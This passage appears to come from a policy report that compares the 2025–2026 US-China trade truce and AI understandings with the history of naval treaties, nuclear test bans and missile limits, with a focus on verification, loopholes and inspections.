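The accounts agree most closely on measures that one government had announced on a known date and could suspend with a single order, and differ most on what China would do afterwards. A general licence could remove much of the delay because it allows repeated shipments without a separate application for each one, but China still decides which exporters receive one.

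Neither side repealed its autumn measure, so each had a finished rule it could bring back when the year ended. This gave both sides a reason to comply but also made any extension subject to bargaining.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they extended the truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The extension kept some tariff relief and delayed China's planned rare-earth restrictions until the new date, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*.

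The May summit had also led to a Board of Trade, through which the two governments would work on selected trade issues. One of its tasks is a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that most of these are non-sensitive, such as farm products and holiday decorations. The White House said in September that the board had begun operating, while China's Commerce Ministry described a video conference on 13 November as its first meeting. Before the May summit, Bown thought such a board could help ensure that promised purchases happen. The board gives officials a regular place to raise shortfalls, which the Geneva statement's open-ended talks did less clearly, but neither government has said that it can rule on them.

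Rare earths remained in dispute throughout. After the Washington summit, the White House said the two sides were working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", without giving a number. This makes a shortfall harder to establish than one against the target of 25 million tonnes of soybeans, because the two governments can disagree indefinitely about what is appropriate. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reported that by November China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for the year but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and that its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war. Beijing's published summary of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls.

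US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that American negotiators had taken all export controls that were national security issues "off the table". Xi had regularly raised those controls with President Biden, and The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) attributes his relative silence in Washington partly to China's growing confidence in its own chips. In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and would respond with tighter limits on rare earths. On that view, the United States broke the agreement on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The United States had kept such controls out of the talks, so in its view the two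 governments had no agreement on them.

### How firms went around the tariffs

While the governments negotiated, American importers were already buying more from other countries. NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026), summarising research by Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor, reports that China supplied about 21% of American imports in 2017 and 9% in the first eight months of 2025. Vietnam's and Mexico's shares each rose by more than 3 percentage points over the same period. Total American imports grew by an average of 5.7% a year from 2017 to 2024. *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade* (Alfaro and Chor, 2025) concludes that the United States has decoupled from China but not from the rest of the world.

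An additional tariff of 20 percentage points, the average for the affected Chinese products, reduced China's share of American imports of a product by an estimated 5 percentage points. Firms first moved the purchases that were easy to move. Firms that depended on specialised parts or long relationships with a supplier changed suppliers mainly after 2020, once it was clear that the tariffs would last. The response to the tariffs of April 2025 was faster, probably because firms had already made plans. A 90-day truce does little to reverse these changes, because firms would not close a new factory in Vietnam over a tariff cut due to expire in August.

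But import shares exaggerate the separation. If a Vietnamese factory assembles a $100 appliance from $70 of Chinese parts, US customs records $100 of imports from Vietnam. Direct imports from China fall by $100 compared with buying the finished appliance there, but only $30 of the work has left China. In their earlier work, *Global Supply Chains*, Alfaro and Chor warned that it was unclear whether the tariffs would reduce American dependence on supply chains linked to China.

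Many firms also expanded elsewhere without leaving China. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student essay on trade and AI, cites a study of Japanese multinationals in China between 2012 and 2022. About 81% had taken some step to reduce their risk, but no more than 20% had decoupled, and 43% had grown in other countries while keeping their Chinese operations. Such rerouting can weaken a tariff without any government breaking a promise, and a bilateral truce does not bind the third countries involved.

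### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The same summits produced a few understandings on AI. None limits compute or model access, and they are much narrower than the trade deals. The earliest came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and non-binding, and it provided no way to check compliance. It left both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their armed forces, including in systems that warn leaders of an attack.

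Earlier that year, Chinese officials had tied progress on AI safety to the removal of American chip controls, according to former members of the Biden administration. By 2026 the two governments were handling the subjects separately. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Washington in September, they scheduled it for November and added a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Greer said nobody had raised export controls in the preparatory AI talks.

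Both governments confirmed the September results but described them differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and named the talks accordingly. The Chinese foreign ministry continued to speak of AI, and its spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the UN should be the main channel for governing it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested more specific topics, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

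An incident channel could provide information that satellites cannot, such as a warning that an attack came from a malfunctioning AI system rather than a government order. But the channel depends on what each side chooses to disclose, and the published accounts mention no inspections or duty to report. Trump said after the summit that he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was ahead.

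The latest understanding concerns military decisions more generally. Bessent said on 20 November 2026, after the Shenzhen meeting, that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the commitment in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An autonomous drone that chooses and attacks a single vehicle would break the first rule but probably not the second.

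That account comes from the American side. China had taken a similar position in public in March, when a defence ministry spokesperson said weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. But control is a stronger requirement than involvement, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target a computer has selected is involved in the decision but may have very little control over it. The Straits Times also mentions "other safeguards" without saying what they are, and describes no monitoring. Even the weaker promise of human involvement would be difficult to check, because satellite photographs of a missile launch cannot show whether a person ordered it.

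## Limits on warships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned large new fleets of battleships, and Japan in particular could not afford a long race. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building battleships, scrap many of those they had, and fix the relative sizes of their fleets. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty, along with France and Italy, on 6 February 1922. The agreement was partial because it set totals for battleships and aircraft carriers but not for any other kind of warship.

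### What the Washington treaty limited

The treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) caps each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and, separately, of carriers. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, none of the navies could start building a new one for ten years.

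| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Cruisers with 8-inch guns begun, February 1922 to April 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 10 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 12 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 6 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 5 |

Japan accepted three tons of capital ships for every five American tons. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. Without these, an American fleet would have found it harder to fight near Japan.

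Navies could build any number of other warships, provided each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. A larger ship, or one with larger guns, counted as a capital ship.

### Cruisers built to the limit

Cruisers are medium-sized warships that scout for the fleet and protect or attack merchant shipping. Most of those built during the war displaced about 4,000 or 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Britain wanted a higher limit because it had new cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns and meant to keep them. Once the treaty allowed 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, few admirals wanted anything smaller, since their ships might have to fight cruisers built to the limit. The maximum became the normal design, much as chipmakers later designed computer chips to a legal threshold.

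Between the signing of the treaty and April 1930, the five navies began only two capital ships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which the treaty specifically allowed Britain to build. In the same period they began 48 cruisers with 8-inch guns. According to a retrospective by the U.S. Naval Institute, the Chief of Naval Operations recommended 10,000-ton cruisers in 1925, along with longer-range submarines and more carrier aviation, to compensate for the Pacific bases lost under the treaty. Congress authorised eight such cruisers but at first paid for only two.

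Tonnage gives a rough measure of how far new cruisers offset the cuts in capital ships. The United States gave up 13 unfinished capital ships that would have displaced about 550,000 tons. Its ten new cruisers displaced at most 100,000 tons, or 18% of that. The share looks much larger for Britain when measured by cost. *Nelson* cost about £7.5 million and a large British cruiser about £2 million, so the British Empire's 15 cruisers cost roughly as much as four battleships. Britain had cancelled four battlecruisers because of the treaty. This comparison overstates the offset, because Britain had also planned more capital ships after those four and would have needed to replace some of its worn-out wartime cruisers anyway.

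Some of the substitution went into aircraft carriers, which replaced battleships as the most important ships in the Pacific war. The United States and Japan each finished two incomplete capital ships as carriers, which the treaty allowed. The treaty also defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards the carrier total. Japan began one of these, *Ryūjō*, in 1929.

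### The failed conference at Geneva

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships, but France and Italy declined. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), the American plan was to apply the Washington ratios to each class of ship, with cruisers defined as ships of 3,000 to 10,000 tons. The United States offered to accept whatever low totals Britain and Japan would.

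Britain wanted about 70 cruisers because it had trade routes all over the world. The United States wanted fewer, larger ships that could cross the Pacific without stopping at bases it could no longer build. The American proposal would have limited each country to 300,000 tons of cruisers. That was enough for 30 ships of 10,000 tons, but 70 ships would have had to average under 4,300 tons. The same tonnage therefore would not have made both countries equally secure, and neither navy would design its fleet around the other's needs.

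The delegates also quarrelled. Before the talks began, the American admiral Hilary Jones threatened Japan with an arms race if it rejected the 10:10:6 ratio for smaller ships, and the senior American diplomat later lost his temper with the British in public. No head of government had much at stake. The conference broke up in August without an agreement, and in early 1929 Congress authorised another 15 large cruisers.

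### The London treaty and the ships that escaped it

The stock-market crash of October 1929 gave governments a stronger reason to save money. In April 1930, in London, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new totals.

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, divides cruisers by gun size. The United States could have 18 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan's allowance was 60% of the American tonnage, less than its navy had demanded. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to build its last three ships slowly and finish them between 1936 and 1938. Until then, Japan would have 108,400 tons to the United States'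 150,000, or 72%. Japan would still have this higher ratio at the next conference, due in 1935.

Designers soon turned to cruisers with smaller guns. Japan began the *Mogami* class in 1931, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on each ship, and the United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns and displaced nearly 10,000 tons. Japan had also designed the *Mogami* class to take 8-inch guns later. Its navy installed them in 1939 and 1940, after the limits had expired, and so gained four more heavy cruisers much faster than it could have built new ones.

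The London treaty closed the gap for small carriers by counting carriers of any size. But it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, with no restriction on speed or weapons, and ships of up to 2,000 tons if they were slow, lightly armed and had no torpedoes. Japan therefore designed the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats, which carried much of a destroyer's armament on a hull of about 535 tons. The boats were top-heavy, and one of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing 100 of its 113 crew. The navy had to remove weapons from the others. France and Italy also built torpedo boats of about 600 tons.

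### Checking without inspectors

Under the Washington treaty, governments had to tell one another when they authorised, began and completed each replacement capital ship or carrier, and give its displacement and main dimensions. They did not have to share such information about cruisers until the London treaty required it within a month of starting and of finishing each ship. This rule also excluded the exempt small ships.

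No treaty provided for inspections. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators had considered a body to carry them out. Governments relied on newspapers, published budgets, naval yearbooks and naval attachés, officers posted to embassies who visited shipyards when their hosts allowed it. These governments spent little on this work. Munson, a US naval officer writing on the history of naval intelligence, reports that the American intelligence office had shrunk to 42 people by 1920 and that funding for attachés was so low that personal wealth often decided who got the job.

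Attachés could count ships fairly well, but they had to estimate each ship's weight from its hull. The treaties used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores but no fuel. For example, a cruiser might be 600 feet long and 67 feet wide, sit 20 feet deep in the water, and fill half of a box with those dimensions. It would displace 402,000 cubic feet of seawater, or about 11,500 tons at 35 cubic feet to the ton. If its government declared a depth of 17.5 feet instead, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 tons. Length and width are easy to check from a photograph, but the depth below the waterline is harder to check and changes with the amount of fuel on board.

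Several navies exceeded the limits. According to Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*, the ship, completed in 1931, had a standard displacement of 11,683 tons, about 17% above the limit. British officials found out only in August 1936, when an explosion on board forced it into the dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. The treaty had four months left by then, and Britain made no formal protest. Japan's heavy cruisers of the *Myōkō* and *Takao* classes displaced about 11,000 tons, partly because builders had trouble controlling the weight of such crowded designs. Other governments suspected this but obtained firm figures only after 1945.

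The United States exceeded one treaty limit by reinterpreting the text. Its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons each, although the treaty allowed 33,000. American officials relied on a clause that let a navy add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when it rebuilt an existing ship, but these two were still under construction. American cruiser designers, by contrast, were so careful to stay within their limit that their first two treaty cruisers came out about 900 tons under it.

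The 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, but the case of *Gorizia* contradicts this. The study also found more violations under treaties with elaborate inspections, such as the one imposed on Germany in 1919, and attributed this to the victors having dictated the terms. That is probably part of the explanation, but inspectors also find violations that nobody would otherwise discover. Without the explosion, historians might have counted *Gorizia* as another case of compliance.

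The lack of inspections could also increase suspicion. American officers believed for years that Japan was fortifying its Pacific islands in breach of the treaty, but Japan kept naval observers out. According to the same study, Japanese records later did not support the charge. American officers had at first rejected inspections, but some came to want them because of these islands.

### The escalator clause

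The London treaty's limits on smaller ships bound only three navies, so its negotiators added an escalator clause to account for building by other countries. A party could raise its own limit if it thought new ships in an outside country threatened its security. It had to tell the other two parties how much it would add and why, but did not need their consent. They could then raise their own limits in the same proportion.

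Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons, an increase of 27%. This entitled the United States to another 40,000 tons and Japan to about 28,000. The clause let Britain respond to its European neighbours without leaving the treaty, but it also let warship building in Europe loosen the limits in the Pacific, where nothing had changed.

### Japan leaves

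Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, won approval for the London treaty only with the emperor's help. A gunman shot him six weeks later, and he eventually died of his wounds. Over the next few years, Admiral Kanji Katō and his allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy. The treaty stayed in force, but the officers who now ran the navy wanted to end it.

In September 1934 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan would demand equality with Britain and the United States, according to The World War II Multimedia Database. Japan gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, and notice from one party ended it for all five, so it expired on 31 December 1936. A battleship took at least three years to build, so the other navies had time to order new ones before Japan could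 finish any. Finke, who cites the treaty as a precedent for limits on AI, recommends only four months' notice for an AI agreement, partly because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time.

The Japanese delegates walked out of a last conference in London in January 1936. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage, and required each government to announce its building plans in advance. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, notes that the treaty capped new cruisers at 8,000 tons and included new escalator clauses, one of which would raise the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches back to 16 if Japan or Italy stayed out. Japan refused in 1937. By then Britain had gone too far with its 14-inch ships to change them, but the United States was able to switch to 16-inch guns.

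In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan would not say, so they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Japan had already begun building *Yamato*, which displaced well over 60,000 tons.

### A race moved or a race delayed

Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the treaties failed to halt naval rivalry and that their breakdown showed the weakness of a system that left out some countries and some kinds of weapon. The cruiser figures support his conclusion. Each time negotiators closed one gap, designers exploited another, and their efforts to gain an advantage within the limits produced some dangerous ships.

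The main evidence for the opposing view is that the three largest navies began only two battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, between the treaty's signing in 1922 and the end of 1936. Britain began two more on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, and the United States and Japan followed later that year. Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget in 1921, and by 1925 its spending had fallen by roughly half. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians today generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending and improved relations, though naval officers kept competing on ship design.

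The treaty's share of the saving is harder to determine. Congress was already trying to cut naval spending in 1921, Japan would have struggled to pay for its planned fleet, and the Depression would have stopped some building in the 1930s. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in the 1920s that each country's economic circumstances restrained its navy more than any treaty did. But governments had started many of the cancelled ships and would probably have finished at least some of them, if only to keep up with their rivals. Cruisers replaced only part of the cancelled tonnage, so the delay in the battleship race seems to have been a real gain, even though much of the competition continued in other types of ship.

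## Nuclear test bans and missile limits, 1963 to 2026

Like the naval treaties, the first nuclear agreements limited what outsiders could observe and left much else unrestricted. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries could keep testing underground as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country's territory, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a short online history.

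### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators had also hoped to ban underground tests, but they could not agree on how to check for them. An explosion pushes rock outwards, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another, so they produce different mixtures of seismic waves. But in the early 1960s, seismologists often could not tell the two apart when the event was small or distant. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained events each year.

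According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's secret history of its own work (1968), the Soviet Union maintained that each country's own instruments were enough to verify a ban, but its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American negotiators initially wanted 10 to 12 and later lowered their demand to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Neither side would compromise further, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

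*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Seismology still affected how much a given number of inspections could detect. Suppose the instruments leave 21 events a year unexplained, and one of them is a secret test. Seven inspections of randomly chosen events would reach the test a third of the time. If better instruments leave only nine events unexplained, three inspections give the same odds. In July 1965 the agency estimated that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963.

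By then the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also doubted that a few inspections would help, because inspectors can visit only the site of a detected event, and a small enough test might go undetected. The chiefs thought such tests could shift the military balance in the Soviet Union's favour, but the agency thought any test small enough to hide would probably matter little.

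### Testing moves underground

The United States carried out about 330 nuclear tests before the treaty and about 700 after it, all of them underground. The Soviet totals were about 220 and 490. Both countries averaged more tests a year after signing than before.

The treaty did little to limit weapons development. Underground tests cost more, and very large ones were difficult, but in 1971 the United States exploded a device of about 5 megatons beneath an Alaskan island. The treaty did much more for public health, because it ended most of the fallout from the three countries' tests. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

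Countries could monitor the ban on atmospheric tests without inspectors, because aircraft could collect the debris and satellites could detect the flash. The rule against underground tests that spread debris across borders was harder to apply. In January 1965 a Soviet explosion released radioactive material that American instruments detected outside the Soviet Union. The United States, whose own tests sometimes leaked, asked for an explanation but did not treat the leak as a reason to leave the treaty.

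### A monitoring system built before its treaty

Scientists began planning a worldwide monitoring network in 1958, when British experts in Geneva proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). Governments never built the network, but by the late 1960s better methods had given seismologists the capability that the United States had asked for in 1963.

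In July 1976 a UN disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how to detect and identify seismic events. At first no negotiations on a complete test ban depended on its work, and it kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Its members agreed on how stations should record and exchange data, then tested the arrangements in worldwide exercises in 1984 and 1991. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes plans for a third exercise as a realistic test of rapid data collection and analysis. That exercise began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and gave them a working prototype of the treaty's seismic network.

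Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It has never entered into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Scientists had solved much of the technical problem in advance, but governments still had to decide whether to stop testing.

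### SALT I and multiple warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for five years, though each side could replace some old land-based launchers with new ones on submarines. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile.

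Engineers had recently learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States began deploying such missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

| | Missile launchers, 1972 | Missile launchers, 1979 | Long-range warheads, 1972 | Long-range warheads, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 5,700 | about 9,200 |
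| Soviet Union | 2,358 | 2,348 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

The warhead figures are American estimates and include bombs and missiles on aircraft. By September 1990, under the counting rules of a later treaty, the totals had reached 10,563 for the United States and 10,271 for the Soviet Union. The launcher limit did not prevent this growth. For example, the United States went from 550 warheads to 1,650 without building new silos by putting three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles.

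SALT I did not cause all of this increase. The United States had developed multiple warheads in the 1960s, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and would probably have deployed many of them without any agreement. But it kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty had removed much of the need to overwhelm those defences. In 1970 the two governments had exchanged proposals to ban multiple warheads. The American proposal required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse, and the Soviet one still allowed testing, in which the United States was ahead. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the SALT negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about the consequences of multiple warheads.

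The Soviet Union also took advantage of a rule in the agreement that let a country enlarge a silo's dimensions by up to 15% when modernising. It replaced many single-warhead SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19, which carried six warheads. The United States had stated its own limit on the size of replacement missiles, but the Soviet Union had never accepted it.

### From satellites to factory gates

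SALT I relied on national technical means, such as each side's own satellites and other sensors, to check compliance. Both SALT I agreements forbade the parties to interfere with these systems or to deliberately conceal weapons in ways that hindered verification. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, which is one reason SALT I limited launchers.

The two governments also created the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva to discuss compliance. The Soviet Union complained there about shelters the United States had put over silos during construction, and the United States later made the shelters smaller. American officials asked about what looked like new Soviet missile silos, and eventually accepted that they were launch-control centres. The commission could clear up misunderstandings but could not force a government to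 stop a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, introduced counting rules for multiple warheads. If a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. For example, if a country tested a missile with ten warheads and then deployed 100 of them with only one warhead each, all 100 still counted against its limit on missiles with multiple warheads. The rule overstated some forces, but neither side had to look inside a missile to apply it. SALT II never entered into force, though both countries largely followed it until 1986.

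The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty required inspections because many of these missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and which satellites could easily lose track of. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories with secrets about stealth aircraft and radar.

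The final treaty allowed short-notice inspections of listed sites and continuous monitoring at the gate of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, but their second stages differed in size. American inspectors checked vehicles leaving the factory that were large enough to carry a banned missile, and used a scanner to measure the second stage through the missile's container. They could identify the missile this way but learned little else about its design. Soviet officials remained wary, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

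The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers, and added detailed data exchanges and a dozen types of inspection. It expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier that stayed the same from one declaration to the next. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

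New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which closed the gap that SALT I had left. It opened a smaller gap by counting each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. It also put no limit on warheads in storage. The United States and Russia both kept missiles with room for more warheads than they carried, so either could have expanded its deployed force without building a new missile.

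### How inspectors would find a false count

Suppose a government declares one warhead on each of the 50 missiles at a base. If 20 of the missiles actually carry three each, the base has 90 warheads instead of 50.

Under New START, inspectors had to give at least 32 hours' notice before entering the country, but they named the base only after they arrived. The host then had to restrict the movement of weapons there and bring the inspectors to the base within a day. At the base, the inspectors received a list of its missiles, with each one's identifier and number of warheads, and chose one to check. Technicians covered the objects on top of the missile to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them. If the list gave the missile one warhead and the inspectors counted three objects, the declaration was false.

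The inspection needs all of these elements to work. Without a declaration for each missile, finding three warheads on one would not contradict anything the host had declared. Without an identifier, the host could show the inspectors another missile and claim it was number 4417. If the host had several weeks' notice, a crew could remove the extra warheads and put them back later.

Inspecting one randomly chosen missile would expose this deception 40% of the time, and doing so on three separate visits would expose it 78% of the time. A government that cheated on only one missile in 50 would face a 2% risk of detection per visit, but it would gain just two warheads, compared with a limit of 1,550.

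### How the INF Treaty ended

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. According to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They said Russia first tested it from a fixed launcher to ranges beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty permitted for missiles not intended for use on land, and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each kind of test could look lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

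The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and later said the missile's range was slightly below 500 kilometres. It put one of the missiles on display in January 2019, but foreign visitors could not judge the range by looking at it. Russia also claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's dispute commission met twice, in 2016 and 2017, without settling either complaint.

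The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 kilometres later that month. Besides objecting to Russia's 9M729 missile, American officials wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the banned range. Inspectors at the gate of a single factory might not have found the 9M729, but without inspections the United States had to rely solely on its own intelligence, much of which it could not publish. NATO as a whole did not endorse the accusation that the missile violated the treaty until December 2018.

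### How New START ended, and what has replaced it

New START lost its inspections years before it expired. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that they stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates their end to 2023, when Russia also halted its data exchanges. The dates differ because inspections were first paused temporarily, and Russia later refused to resume them. In August 2022 Russia blocked an attempt to restart inspections, and President Vladimir Putin suspended its participation in the treaty the following February.

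Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. Each could still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but neither could directly check the number of warheads on a missile. Fox News cites estimates of about 1,700 deployed warheads on each side. Such estimates usually count the weapons at bomber bases individually, so they do not prove a breach of the 1,550 limit.

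New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that in Abu Dhabi the two countries discussed the need for new talks and agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces. Asked about an informal deal to keep the limits for six months, the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal.

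No treaty has replaced it. In 2026, the United States gave Russia and China detailed proposals for first steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington and Moscow were holding no dialogue on the subject. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

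China argues that the United States and Russia should first make large cuts. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three countries, which might help them avoid misunderstandings but would not limit any weapons.

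Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe this as part of a longer decline. Their database of 128 arms control treaties includes 17 new agreements with independent verification from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. They conclude that such agreements need mutual trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman disagree that trust is needed, because with enough monitoring a state can detect cheating in time to respond, and they ask why states so often refuse that monitoring.

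### When openness becomes dangerous

They answer that an agreement must meet two requirements. The monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state gains nothing by trying. But its inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the agreement. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to destroy the base.

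Their model expresses the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount for future gains, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt if it has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if it gets caught, and also if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known.

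Suppose that λ is 10%, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, so the chance of losing the reward must be at least 50%. This requires a detection rate of about 44%. If satellites already detect 60% of violations, the two states can reach an agreement without inspectors. If satellites detect only 20%, inspections have to raise the rate to 44%, which they can do if the inspected state would still be safe at that rate. If it would be exposed to attack above 35%, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they will not reach an agreement.

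Coe and Vaynman's clearest evidence comes from Iraq, which obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. But the office that concealed them also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspections that could have proved Iraq's compliance would also have shown how he was guarded. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide.

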